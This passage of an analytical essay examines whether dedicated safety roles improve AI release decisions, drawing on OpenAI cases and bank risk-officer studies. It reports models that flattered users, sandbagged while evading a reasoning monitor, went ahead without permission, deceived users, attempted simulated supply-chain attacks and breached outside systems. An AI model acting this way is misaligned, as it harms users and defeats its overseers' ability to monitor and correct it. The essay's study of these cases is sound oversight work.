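Jan Leike also had a dedicated role, as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, until he resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his view that safety culture and processes had lost out to products over the preceding years. According to Fortune (2025), he also wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership.

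Leike knew first-hand about those disagreements and the computing power his team received. His team researched future systems and was not the one that examined each product before launch. His statement about the whole company's safety processes may well be right, but it covers more than the work he led. The reported shortage of computing power is easier to check because OpenAI had promised the team a specific share. Outsiders rarely have such a figure to check a departing employee's complaint against.

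Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 is less informative about releases. Sharma, who headed the company's Safeguards Research team, wrote in his farewell letter that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he did not specify why he was leaving, but he said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". Tech Brew (2026) reports that he also described constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, and said that the dangers he had in mind went beyond AI and that he planned to study poetry.

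The pressure Sharma experienced could have come from a launch schedule, from colleagues or from his own ambitions. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic highest for describing a senior risk officer in its policy. Sharma's letter can't support the conclusion that such a post makes no difference, because he identified no release that the officer should have stopped.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned the same week over the advertising in ChatGPT, whose users had given the company what she called an "archive of human candor". OpenAI said that it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig predicted, based partly on Facebook's history, that the incentives created by advertising would lead the company to abandon these promises.

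Her objection concerned a harm that the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't cover, because the framework deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths, which advertising is very unlikely to cause. An ethicist would be more likely to raise this kind of objection, and OpenAI employed Chloé Bakalar as its ethicist at the time, so the lack of such a role can't explain what happened. Perhaps nobody asked Bakalar, or she advised against the plan and was overruled, or she thought the safeguards were good enough. Each possibility would suggest something different about how valuable Bakalar's role was.

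These accounts call for different remedies, and only one is simply to create a role.

| Complaint | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the job | The volunteers interviewed by Rakova and colleagues | Appoint someone and count the work in performance reviews |
| Someone has the job but too few resources | Leike's team and its computing power | A fixed budget that other teams can't take |
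| Someone has the job but can't change decisions | The workers in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* | Written authority to delay a release |
| Decision-makers expect to fix problems later | Robinson on OpenAI's culture | Leaders from other safety fields, or limits set from outside |
| The business model creates the problem | Hitzig on advertising | A different source of income, or enforceable promises to users |

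### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

People who resign publicly are not a random sample of staff, because employees who are content with a company's safety work have little reason to write publicly about it. If OpenAI has about 200 people working on safety, as Zico Kolter testified, five public critics would be 2.5% of them. The other 195 might all be satisfied, or many might agree with the critics but stay because they think they can do more good inside. An anonymous survey asking all 200 whether their findings had ever changed a launch would be far more informative than another public resignation.

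From at least 2019, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned, which for many made up most of their pay. The practice became public in May 2024 because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave the details to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. The lack of public criticism from people who left in those years is therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied.

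Money can also bias the accounts that do appear. After Robinson's essay, some readers proposed that anyone who publicly leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and have sold, according to ifanr's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信* (2026), a Chinese article about his resignation. They suspected that people find it easier to follow their conscience once they are rich. Disclosure would be useful, but wealth doesn't make a claim false. If financial insecurity keeps engineers quiet, as Widder and colleagues found, those who can afford to speak will tend to be senior and well paid. They may have seen more of how executives make decisions, while a junior tester who needs the job to stay in the country may know more about what went wrong in a test.

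In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on access to sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, replied that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he thought it crucial to know what kind of information the three had mishandled, because only that could show whether such a damaging step was justified. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, colleagues who don't know the details may become more cautious about sharing evidence of a fault.

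Internal channels might reduce this problem. Employees at OpenAI can report suspected violations of the *Preparedness Framework*, and the company promises to track and investigate them. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework only 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, because it guarantees neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends both protections for a public programme to which AI employees could report breaches of regulations. It also recommends financial rewards, advice for people considering a report, and enough staff to handle the reports. The study covers 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, in cases from 1978 to 2020. All 30 came forward, so the cases show more about what helps a whistleblower than about how many people stayed silent.

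Experts can be reluctant to be identified even when answering a survey about good practice. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a 2023 survey, names some of its participants, including staff of Google DeepMind, but leaves out the names of 18 others who did not give permission to publish them. The survey asked what developers ought to do, so its results can't confirm or contradict what employees report about their own companies.

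Several accounts may share a single cause. Robinson wrote that he agreed with other recently departed staff and was joining "a parade of former colleagues". He had his own experience, but he had also read or heard about theirs, and all of them had just lived through the Hugging Face break-in. Counting each resignation as separate confirmation would exaggerate the evidence. The interview studies are useful because they cover other companies, earlier years and people still in their jobs. Their biases are somewhat different, but they describe similar shortages of time and influence.

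An article in The Atlantic in May 2025 drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. The Atlantic article described Sam Altman as apparently trying to get around safety processes to save time before the board briefly removed him in late 2023. The directors had already found that he had not been open with them about several issues, including a breach of the rules of OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board. If that is right, OpenAI had a dedicated body for reviewing releases, but someone still bypassed its procedure. However, only a few of the interviewees are likely to have witnessed any one event.

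Current employees of these companies don't all want more caution. When OpenAI's board removed Altman, pressure from employees and investors helped bring him back within five days. Many of those employees may have been worried about the company's survival or their shares, and may have had no particular view on release procedures. Still, the episode is a reason not to assume that current employees privately share the critics' opinions.

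In 2024, several current and former employees of frontier developers, joined by other AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites in its discussion of whistleblowers. Current employees took a risk by signing, so their signatures are some evidence that the concern extended beyond people who had already left. The letter was about employees' freedom to warn others, so signing it does not show whether someone wanted a safety officer with a veto or thought product teams should do all the safety work.

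## Release decisions that can be reconstructed

Employees' accounts give a general picture of how companies treat safety work, but disputes about a company's culture are hard to settle. A single release is easier to examine because an outsider can ask who was responsible for the safety review, what they found, who made the decision, what the company released and what happened afterwards. All the decisions described here are OpenAI's. It went ahead with two releases in 2024 and 2025 that its staff had doubts about, and it delayed, restricted or cancelled several others between July 2025 and September 2026.

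### GPT-4o and a week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, in May 2024. This was its first big chance to use the *Preparedness Framework*, and Aleksander Madry's preparedness team was responsible for the tests. Three people familiar with what happened later told The Washington Post, in a report that the Sun Journal reprinted, that some safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

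A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said a week was enough to complete the tests, though he accepted the timing had been "squeezed". His team had rehearsed for several weeks so that it could start as soon as it received the model. It had evaluators ready in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

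We can learn more about the release from this plan than from the party. A tester who found a serious fault would only have had to ask executives to swap one version for another, a much smaller request than cancelling a launch. But the plan also protected the launch date. The team could influence which version OpenAI launched in May, but neither account suggests that it could have postponed the launch. A fault that took three weeks to find would not have triggered the plan.

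Employees expected the model to pass, which makes a short test less worrying. If an earlier version scores far below a danger threshold and the final one is only slightly more capable, repeating every test adds little. In a safety update that year, OpenAI said more than 70 outside experts had helped assess GPT-4o and it had built tests around the weaknesses they found in earlier versions. It reported that the model did not score above "Medium", the highest rating it then allowed for release, in any category of severe risk.

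The Safety Advisory Group was in a weaker position than the testers. Before the launch, the preparedness team warned the group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. Asking for more evidence was one of the group's few options, but the fixed launch date left no time to collect it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners. She said it had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future. A company representative described the lesson as "Let's not do it again", but within a year the Financial Times reported even shorter testing times. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet launch dates. He left before the GPT-4o tests, so his account supports the claim of a pattern but not the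 details of this case.

OpenAI's leaders set the date, but none of the people quoted named whoever gave the final approval.

### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o that was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first post on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is the most detailed account available of how OpenAI approved a release it later regretted.

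OpenAI ran automated tests on such updates to measure personality and skills such as maths and coding. Staff checked whether the model would help people with harmful aims, and a bad result could block the launch. Experienced model designers spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally called a "vibe check". A small number of users then tried the update, and staff compared their reactions with those of people using the old version.

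The automated results generally looked good, and the users liked the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were worried about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between holding back an update that had scored well and launching it despite a doubt that nobody could measure. It launched the update, and afterwards described this as "the wrong call".

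The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and user trials overrule the experts. That is fair, but the mistake was more likely because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Apparently nobody had the job of checking for sycophancy before a launch. An ethicist might have asked for such a check, though Chloé Bakalar did not join OpenAI until that August.

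OpenAI had also decided in advance which findings could stop a launch. Results from misuse tests could, while it had mostly used its tests for deception and invented facts to track progress. The expert testers could raise doubts, but the existing process did not specify what should happen when they did.

OpenAI gave more weight to what it could measure, a problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. It had done much the same in training, when it based part of the model's reward on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, even though people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that using these ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users' immediate approval then helped to persuade OpenAI that the update was ready.

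This alone doesn't justify giving expert testers a veto over every update. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it did not say how often testers had doubts about those that turned out well. If testers objected to four updates and only one was harmful, a veto would delay three good updates to stop one bad one. With so many users, this could easily be worthwhile, because a delay deprives them of a slightly better chatbot for a few weeks, while a sycophantic one might harm somebody in a mental health crisis by encouraging them. But a company can't judge whether the delays are worthwhile without recording its testers' doubts and what became of them.

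OpenAI corrected the fault quickly, and users had the faulty version for roughly five days at most. Staff monitored use of the update over the weekend and changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI used "we" for the people who tested the update, the people who approved it and the people who regretted it. A reader therefore can't tell who overruled the testers or who would make the judgement next time, which is an example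 of Thompson's problem of many hands.

### Two projects held back without published findings

In July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed the release of an open-weight model. The OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives Sam Altman's reasons. OpenAI wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and it could not take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI released open weights the following month.

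Altman's second reason is a good one. When OpenAI launched the sycophantic update, it could restore the old version within days. It couldn't recall published weights, so it had to catch any problems in testing before release. A company that relies on iterative deployment should be most cautious about releases it can't reverse, as OpenAI was here. But the delay alone doesn't show whether reviewers had found a problem or simply wanted more time.

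In March 2026, OpenAI shelved an "adult mode" that would have let ChatGPT hold sexually explicit conversations. According to the Financial Times, as summarised in Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), the company wanted long-term research on how intimate chats with AI affect users and society, because there was little hard data. This kind of harm falls well outside the *Preparedness Framework*, so the decision shows that a company can hold back a product without a severe-risk threshold. OpenAI's motives may have been mixed, since an executive who cancels a project to save money also has reason to cite safety. Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core business, according to TNW, and OpenAI also dropped its video app Sora.

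### GPT-6 Astra

There is much more evidence on GPT-6 Astra. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and it published this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its staff had begun to see the relevant results only a few days earlier. OpenAI attributed the conclusion to internal evaluations and expert assessments but did not name the people responsible. Its framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the job of deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

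The company acted before it was certain. It paused internal work until it met stricter security rules, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and said it would ask government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. Help Net Security reported that adopting the stricter rules caused significant costs and delays to research.

By 1 September, the testers had a firmer answer. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also produced working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. An adequate review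 should include replacing a test that may have lost its value, but a team with only a few days might have stopped at the perfect score.

OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards made Astra safe enough to release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised or manipulative requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The real figure could be much lower or higher, because OpenAI chose difficult requests and repeated attempts are not independent. The calculation mainly shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone and added other filters, monitoring and stricter treatment of high-risk accounts.

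OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity features at first, with wider access for defenders to follow.

The public safety report was detailed and included unflattering results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that staff monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, and that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what this reasoning revealed. In one experiment, OpenAI told models to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. An automated monitor that read the reasoning caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time, but caught Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

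OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that Astra had hidden its reasoning because researchers told it to, and that in other tests it respected safety restrictions more often than Sol. In one of these tests, researchers gave the models very hard or impossible tasks in a simulation, to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. Sol tried to in 56% of the runs and Astra in none. However, a model's good behavior in a test is less reassuring if it can tell that it is being tested. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider the model's awareness of being tested. On 22 September it also corrected some health scores that a faulty set-up had distorted.

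The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra had abilities that might help it evade monitoring. It could not finish testing Astra as an agent, and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Later in September, the institute reported that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that these attacks were simulated too. OpenAI's own simulation had suggested the opposite. The tests differed, so both results may be right, but anyone who had seen only OpenAI's would have formed too favourable a view of Astra.

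Competition does not seem to have prevented the delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its wider pause in training days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on. Both companies were preparing to go public, so OpenAI had something to lose. This is weak evidence against Helen Toner's fear that no company will wait while its rivals press ahead. But OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after its first announcement, in a week when Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI would have spent some of those days preparing the launch anyway.

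### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

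Testers had found that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also less likely than GPT-6 Astra to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off. Customers want a persistent agent, but one that is too persistent may go around a restriction instead of stopping to ask. A product team judged on completed tasks could easily have seen the new version as an improvement.

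The decision contrasts sharply with that of April 2025, although in both cases the fault was in the model's behaviour rather than an ability to cause mass harm. One difference is the evidence. In 2025 the testers had a feeling, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI had also promised in May 2025 to let deception block a launch. The cancellation fits that promise, although Jain did not give it as the reason. Finally, OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so shelving its successor meant giving up an improvement rather than a whole product.

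The timing makes it hard to say how much the test results alone influenced the decision. OpenAI cancelled the launch a day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time that suggests the decision was not just for show. But Altman had backed calls for a slower pace earlier that month, and the company was already dealing with a different model that had reached the internet on 20 September during training that was supposed to be offline. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. ITHome reported that OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. The company's August rules had given staff 30 minutes to establish that such an alarm was false or pause the work, so having permission to stop a run evidently did not ensure that staff stopped it promptly. OpenAI has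 since built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. Outsiders know less about this model than about GPT-6 Astra, because companies write system cards for models they launch. Neither Jain nor the press reports identified the two evaluations the model did badly on, and Jain's explanation didn't make clear who decided to hold it back. Under the 2025 framework, it would have been the chief executive or someone he designated.

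### Comparing the cases

The table applies the four-part definition of responsible release to the models for which there is enough evidence.

| Release | Adequate tests beforehand | Findings could change the decision | Public report | Later faults corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Disputed; one week, which OpenAI called sufficient | Partly; a bad result would have changed the version but perhaps not the date | Partly; employees revealed the rushed schedule | OpenAI promised more time for later tests |
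| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No; no launch test for sycophancy | Partly; misuse tests could block it, but testers' doubts did not | Poor at launch, detailed eight days later | Yes; OpenAI restored the old version within about five days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Mostly; extensive, but outside testers were short of time | Yes; OpenAI delayed it and restricted access | Yes; including serious weaknesses | Partly; OpenAI amended the system card |
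| GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled September 2026 | Apparently; the tests found the faults before launch | Yes; OpenAI cancelled the launch | Little; a short explanation through the press | Does not apply |

OpenAI did better in 2026 than in 2024 and 2025, most clearly on whether findings could change a decision. The 2025 update was the clearest failure. OpenAI had skilled reviewers, asked for their opinion before the launch, heard a correct warning and went ahead anyway, because their opinion was not decisive. More reviewers would probably not have changed the outcome, but a rule that unresolved doubts delay a launch might have, as might a pre-launch test for sycophancy.

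OpenAI held back one of two products when it had a head of Preparedness and three of four when it apparently had none, though this may not be a meaningful pattern. It had a head when it launched GPT-4o on schedule in 2024 and when it shelved the adult mode in March 2026. It apparently had none when it released the sycophantic update, postponed the open-weight model, delayed GPT-6 Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

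These cases don't show that OpenAI is more careful without a head of Preparedness. There are so few that one different decision would reverse the comparison. The role also had little to do with flattery or erotic chat, which the framework doesn't cover. OpenAI's models had become far more dangerous by the time it restrained them, so it might have delayed Astra however it had assigned responsibility for preparedness. It had much less reason to delay GPT-4o.

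The way these cases became known distorts the comparison too. Employees revealed the GPT-4o schedule because they were unhappy with it. Millions of users could see the sycophantic update. OpenAI announced Astra's delay, which made the company look responsible. The comparison would miss a launch that a reviewer quietly improved, or one where a reviewer lost an argument in private and nothing went wrong. David Robinson alone oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, most of which led to no public dispute about how OpenAI approved them.

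There is also no comparison group. The ideal test would compare two similar companies with equally worrying results, only one of which had a separate safety team. All the decisions here come from one company, which reorganised its staff, changed its rules and built stronger models over the same period. These decisions can't show how Google or xAI would have acted.

### Astra and the reported break-up of the Preparedness team

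The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026, but OpenAI denies this. About a week later, the company held back Astra. TNW wrote that OpenAI showed this restraint just after losing the team most associated with it.

According to the report, OpenAI reached a finding overnight, published it the next day and accepted a delay. If that is right, it counts against the claim that a company needs a separate team to restrain itself, because anyone who held that view strongly should have expected OpenAI to miss the danger or play it down.

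How much the delay counts as evidence depends on what else could have caused it. OpenAI had a recent reason for caution, because some of its models had breached Hugging Face during testing in July. Suppose that, without the breach, a company that had just lost its team would hold such a model back 20% of the time if separate teams are essential and 60% of the time if they are not. A delay would then triple the odds that separate teams are not essential. Now suppose the breach frightened executives enough to raise those figures to 80% and 90%. The same delay would multiply the odds by only 1.125, which is hardly any evidence. These figures are invented, but the breach must have moved the real ones in this direction.

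The delay is even weaker evidence on whether a company needs dedicated roles at all. OpenAI still had a written definition of Critical, so its staff did not have to persuade anyone that Astra's results were alarming in principle. It still had the Safety Advisory Group to judge whether the model met that definition. Jain was head of safety, and by OpenAI's account a research leader for cybersecurity reported to Jain. These people had safety as their main job. At most, OpenAI replaced one dedicated team with several dedicated owners, rather than leaving the work to whichever engineers had time. If OpenAI's denial is accurate, the team had lost only its leader.

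A danger with no threshold and no named lead would better test shared responsibility. The sycophantic update was close to such a danger, and OpenAI released it.

OpenAI's leaders may have felt that something was missing. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that when Madry came back in October, Altman wrote that he was grateful to him for taking this work on and called the safety challenges ahead immense. Altman would have had less reason to ask Madry if he had thought the summer's arrangements fully adequate, but he may equally have wanted more help simply because the models had become more capable.

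TNW proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI would announce its next pause or somebody else would discover it. The result for GPT-6.1 Astra was mixed, because a newspaper broke the story but the head of safety systems explained the decision on the record.

OpenAI probably has the evidence to settle much of this, because its framework requires it to document what the Safety Advisory Group decided and why. If the group recommended restricting Astra on 6 August and the chief executive agreed, much of the credit belongs to a standing body that survived the July reorganisation. If executives acted before the group had advised them, they were more likely reacting to the July breach, which may be less fresh in their minds when the next model is ready.

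## Evidence from banks, spaceflight and other industries

There are too few frontier developers for a statistical comparison, even if all of them opened their records. Hundreds of banks publish accounts and name their senior staff, so researchers can check whether those with a stronger risk officer lost less money. NASA ran only one space shuttle programme, but public inquiries into its two fatal accidents described what the safety staff did beforehand.

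### Banks with powerful risk officers

A chief risk officer watches for large losses across a bank's whole business. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) measured how much power these officers had at 72 large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1994 to 2009. Their index combines six facts. Four concern the officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience and whether it met more often than average.

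They compared the index with each company's tail risk, meaning the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average fall was 4.7%. When a company's score was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average), its tail risk the next year was between 5.4% and 13.2% lower, depending on the method. That would turn a fall of 4.7% into one of about 4.1% to 4.4%, a modest improvement. Companies with high scores in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

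The index mostly measures chief risk officers' power, because all the companies had one by 2008, up from 40% in 1994. Even in 2009, fewer than half the officers were among their company's five best-paid executives.

The main weakness is that a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more power, without the second causing the first. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that did worst in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 later had weaker risk management than the others, and they didn't strengthen it any faster. When the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in culture, the link between stronger risk management and lower tail risk remained. But a bank may also respond to a recent scare by cutting its risks and promoting its risk officer in the same year. Further tests suggested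 that this could not explain the whole result, though the researchers admitted that the two explanations were very hard to separate. A comparison of AI companies would have the same problem, since an already careful developer is more likely to appoint a strong head of safety.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared how 372 American banks organized risk management in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank lost 38% of its value. Banks with a chief risk officer on the executive board did no better than the rest, and neither did banks with a dedicated risk committee. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board of directors did significantly better, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse.

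This is the most direct evidence available on whether a risk officer should answer to the chief executive, but it depends on very few banks. Aebi and his co-authors could establish the reporting line for only 85. The risk officer reported to the board at seven of these and to the chief executive at six. If two or three of the seven had avoided risky mortgages for an unrelated reason, the result might disappear. The researchers also had no good way to rule out that other differences between the banks explained the result.

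Their explanation is still plausible. A chief executive wants growth, and a risk officer's job is to limit the risks taken to get it, so an officer who reports to the chief executive has to persuade the person whose plans are in question. Aebi and colleagues also explain why banks might not want a strong officer in good times. Before the crisis, banks earned returns of around 30% on their shareholders' money. An officer who reduced a bank's risks then would have made it look worse than its competitors, and its shares might have fallen. An AI company that delays a model while its rivals launch theirs is in a similar position.

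Reporting to the board helps only if the directors want caution. In the same study, banks with more independent directors and banks with more directors from finance tended to do worse in the crisis, although neither pattern was statistically significant in every test. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed managers to make money for shareholders by taking risks that looked sensible at the time. A safety officer at an AI company could therefore report to the board and find that the directors are as keen to launch as the chief executive.

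### How a risk officer could add to the danger

In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied how the 157 largest American banks used derivatives from 1995 to 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. Banks with a chief risk officer made more use of the riskiest kinds, including credit derivatives and privately negotiated options, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked. They did not make more use of futures and forwards, which are older and safer, so they were probably not just trading more of everything.

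The sociologists propose two mechanisms, one of which concerns what risk officers wanted. Banks had hired risk specialists in the 1980s to help with a series of crises, but the specialists lost influence when the economy boomed in the 1990s. They responded by presenting themselves as able to increase profits, and aimed for the highest return for a given amount of risk.

Suppose a bank allows its traders to risk $100 million and they are risking only $60 million. A cautious risk officer sees the remaining $40 million as protection against mistakes, but one who wants the best return sees it as waste and can use derivatives to take on more risk. In the American Sociological Association's account of the study, Pernell said that risk officers thought this margin "didn't serve shareholders" and took risk up to the allowed limit.

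Pernell, Jung and Dobbin call the other mechanism organisational licensing. Once a bank had a senior officer for risk, the managers of its trading desks felt that somebody was dealing with the problem and policed their own behaviour less. This is the best empirical support for Chloé Bakalar's view that ethics should be everyone's responsibility, because it suggests that making one person responsible can make others less careful.

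This could leave the company in the earlier invented example worse off. Its product staff had a 0.40 chance of finding and reporting a serious fault. Suppose the company appoints one safety officer, who has a 0.20 chance of doing so, and the product staff relax until their own chance is also 0.20. The chance that at least one of them reports the fault falls to 1 − (0.80 × 0.80), or 0.36. With the larger team in the original example, whose chance was 0.54, the combined chance would still rise to about 0.63. The danger is greatest when a company makes a prominent appointment and gives the person few staff.

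However, the appointments may not have caused the trading. A bank that planned to buy complicated derivatives had a good reason to appoint a risk officer first, and Ellul and Yerramilli found that companies with larger derivatives businesses had stronger risk management. Holding more derivatives also doesn't necessarily mean losing more money, because banks use some of them as insurance. Many Canadian banks appointed chief risk officers before the crisis without getting into nearly as much trouble. Pernell wondered whether Canadian officers had different aims or chief executives and investors there controlled them better.

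The two American studies can both be right, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured mostly how powerful the officer was, while the sociologists measured whether the bank had one. A powerful officer's aims also matter more. If an AI company judged its head of safety by how many launches went out on time, giving that person more authority could easily make its releases less careful.

### Roles that banks had to create

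After the financial crisis, the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. This was close to an experiment, because some banks had to create roles they had not chosen to have.

In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to study a law that required banks to have risk committees and risk officers. To separate the law's effect from changes that affected all banks, they measured how much risk changed at banks that had to add these roles, then subtracted the change at banks that already complied. Risk fell after the law passed, but the researchers found no sign that the committees caused the fall, and weak evidence that the risk officers increased risk.

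CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) summarises a later version of the study, with data up to 2018. Across 120 variations of the analysis, the roles were associated with significantly lower risk in 3%, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant difference in 83%. If "significantly" refers to the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction, so the 3% is roughly what we would expect if the roles had no effect. The 14% is harder to attribute to chance, but the variations reuse the same banks, so one unusual group of banks could affect many of the results.

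This research design deals better with the problem of cautious banks than the earlier studies do, but it mostly tests only whether a bank had someone with the title of risk officer. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether that person had the right experience or reported directly to the chief executive and the risk committee, as the law required. Too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold to compare those just above it with those just below, which also makes the evidence on risk officers weaker than the evidence on committees.

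*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found that banks forced to create a risk committee did not become less risky, while banks that had created one voluntarily had lower risk, especially when its members knew more about risk. The voluntary group had smaller losses on its worst days, but its share prices were more volatile overall. The difference between the two groups could mean that a committee reduces risk only if the bank wants it to, or that banks that want to control risk do so with or without a committee.

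Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of 14 risk committees, who described questioning managers closely and having direct access to senior risk staff. The researchers concluded that the committees did more than approve whatever management proposed, although tasks required by regulators took up much of their time. Chairs are likely to describe their own committees favourably, so the interviews are better evidence of how committees spend their time than of how often they change a decision.

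Banks with both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee can still make large mistakes. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan Chase had both when its London investment office lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012. One loss at one bank is little evidence of how many losses such roles prevent, but it makes their existence less reassuring.

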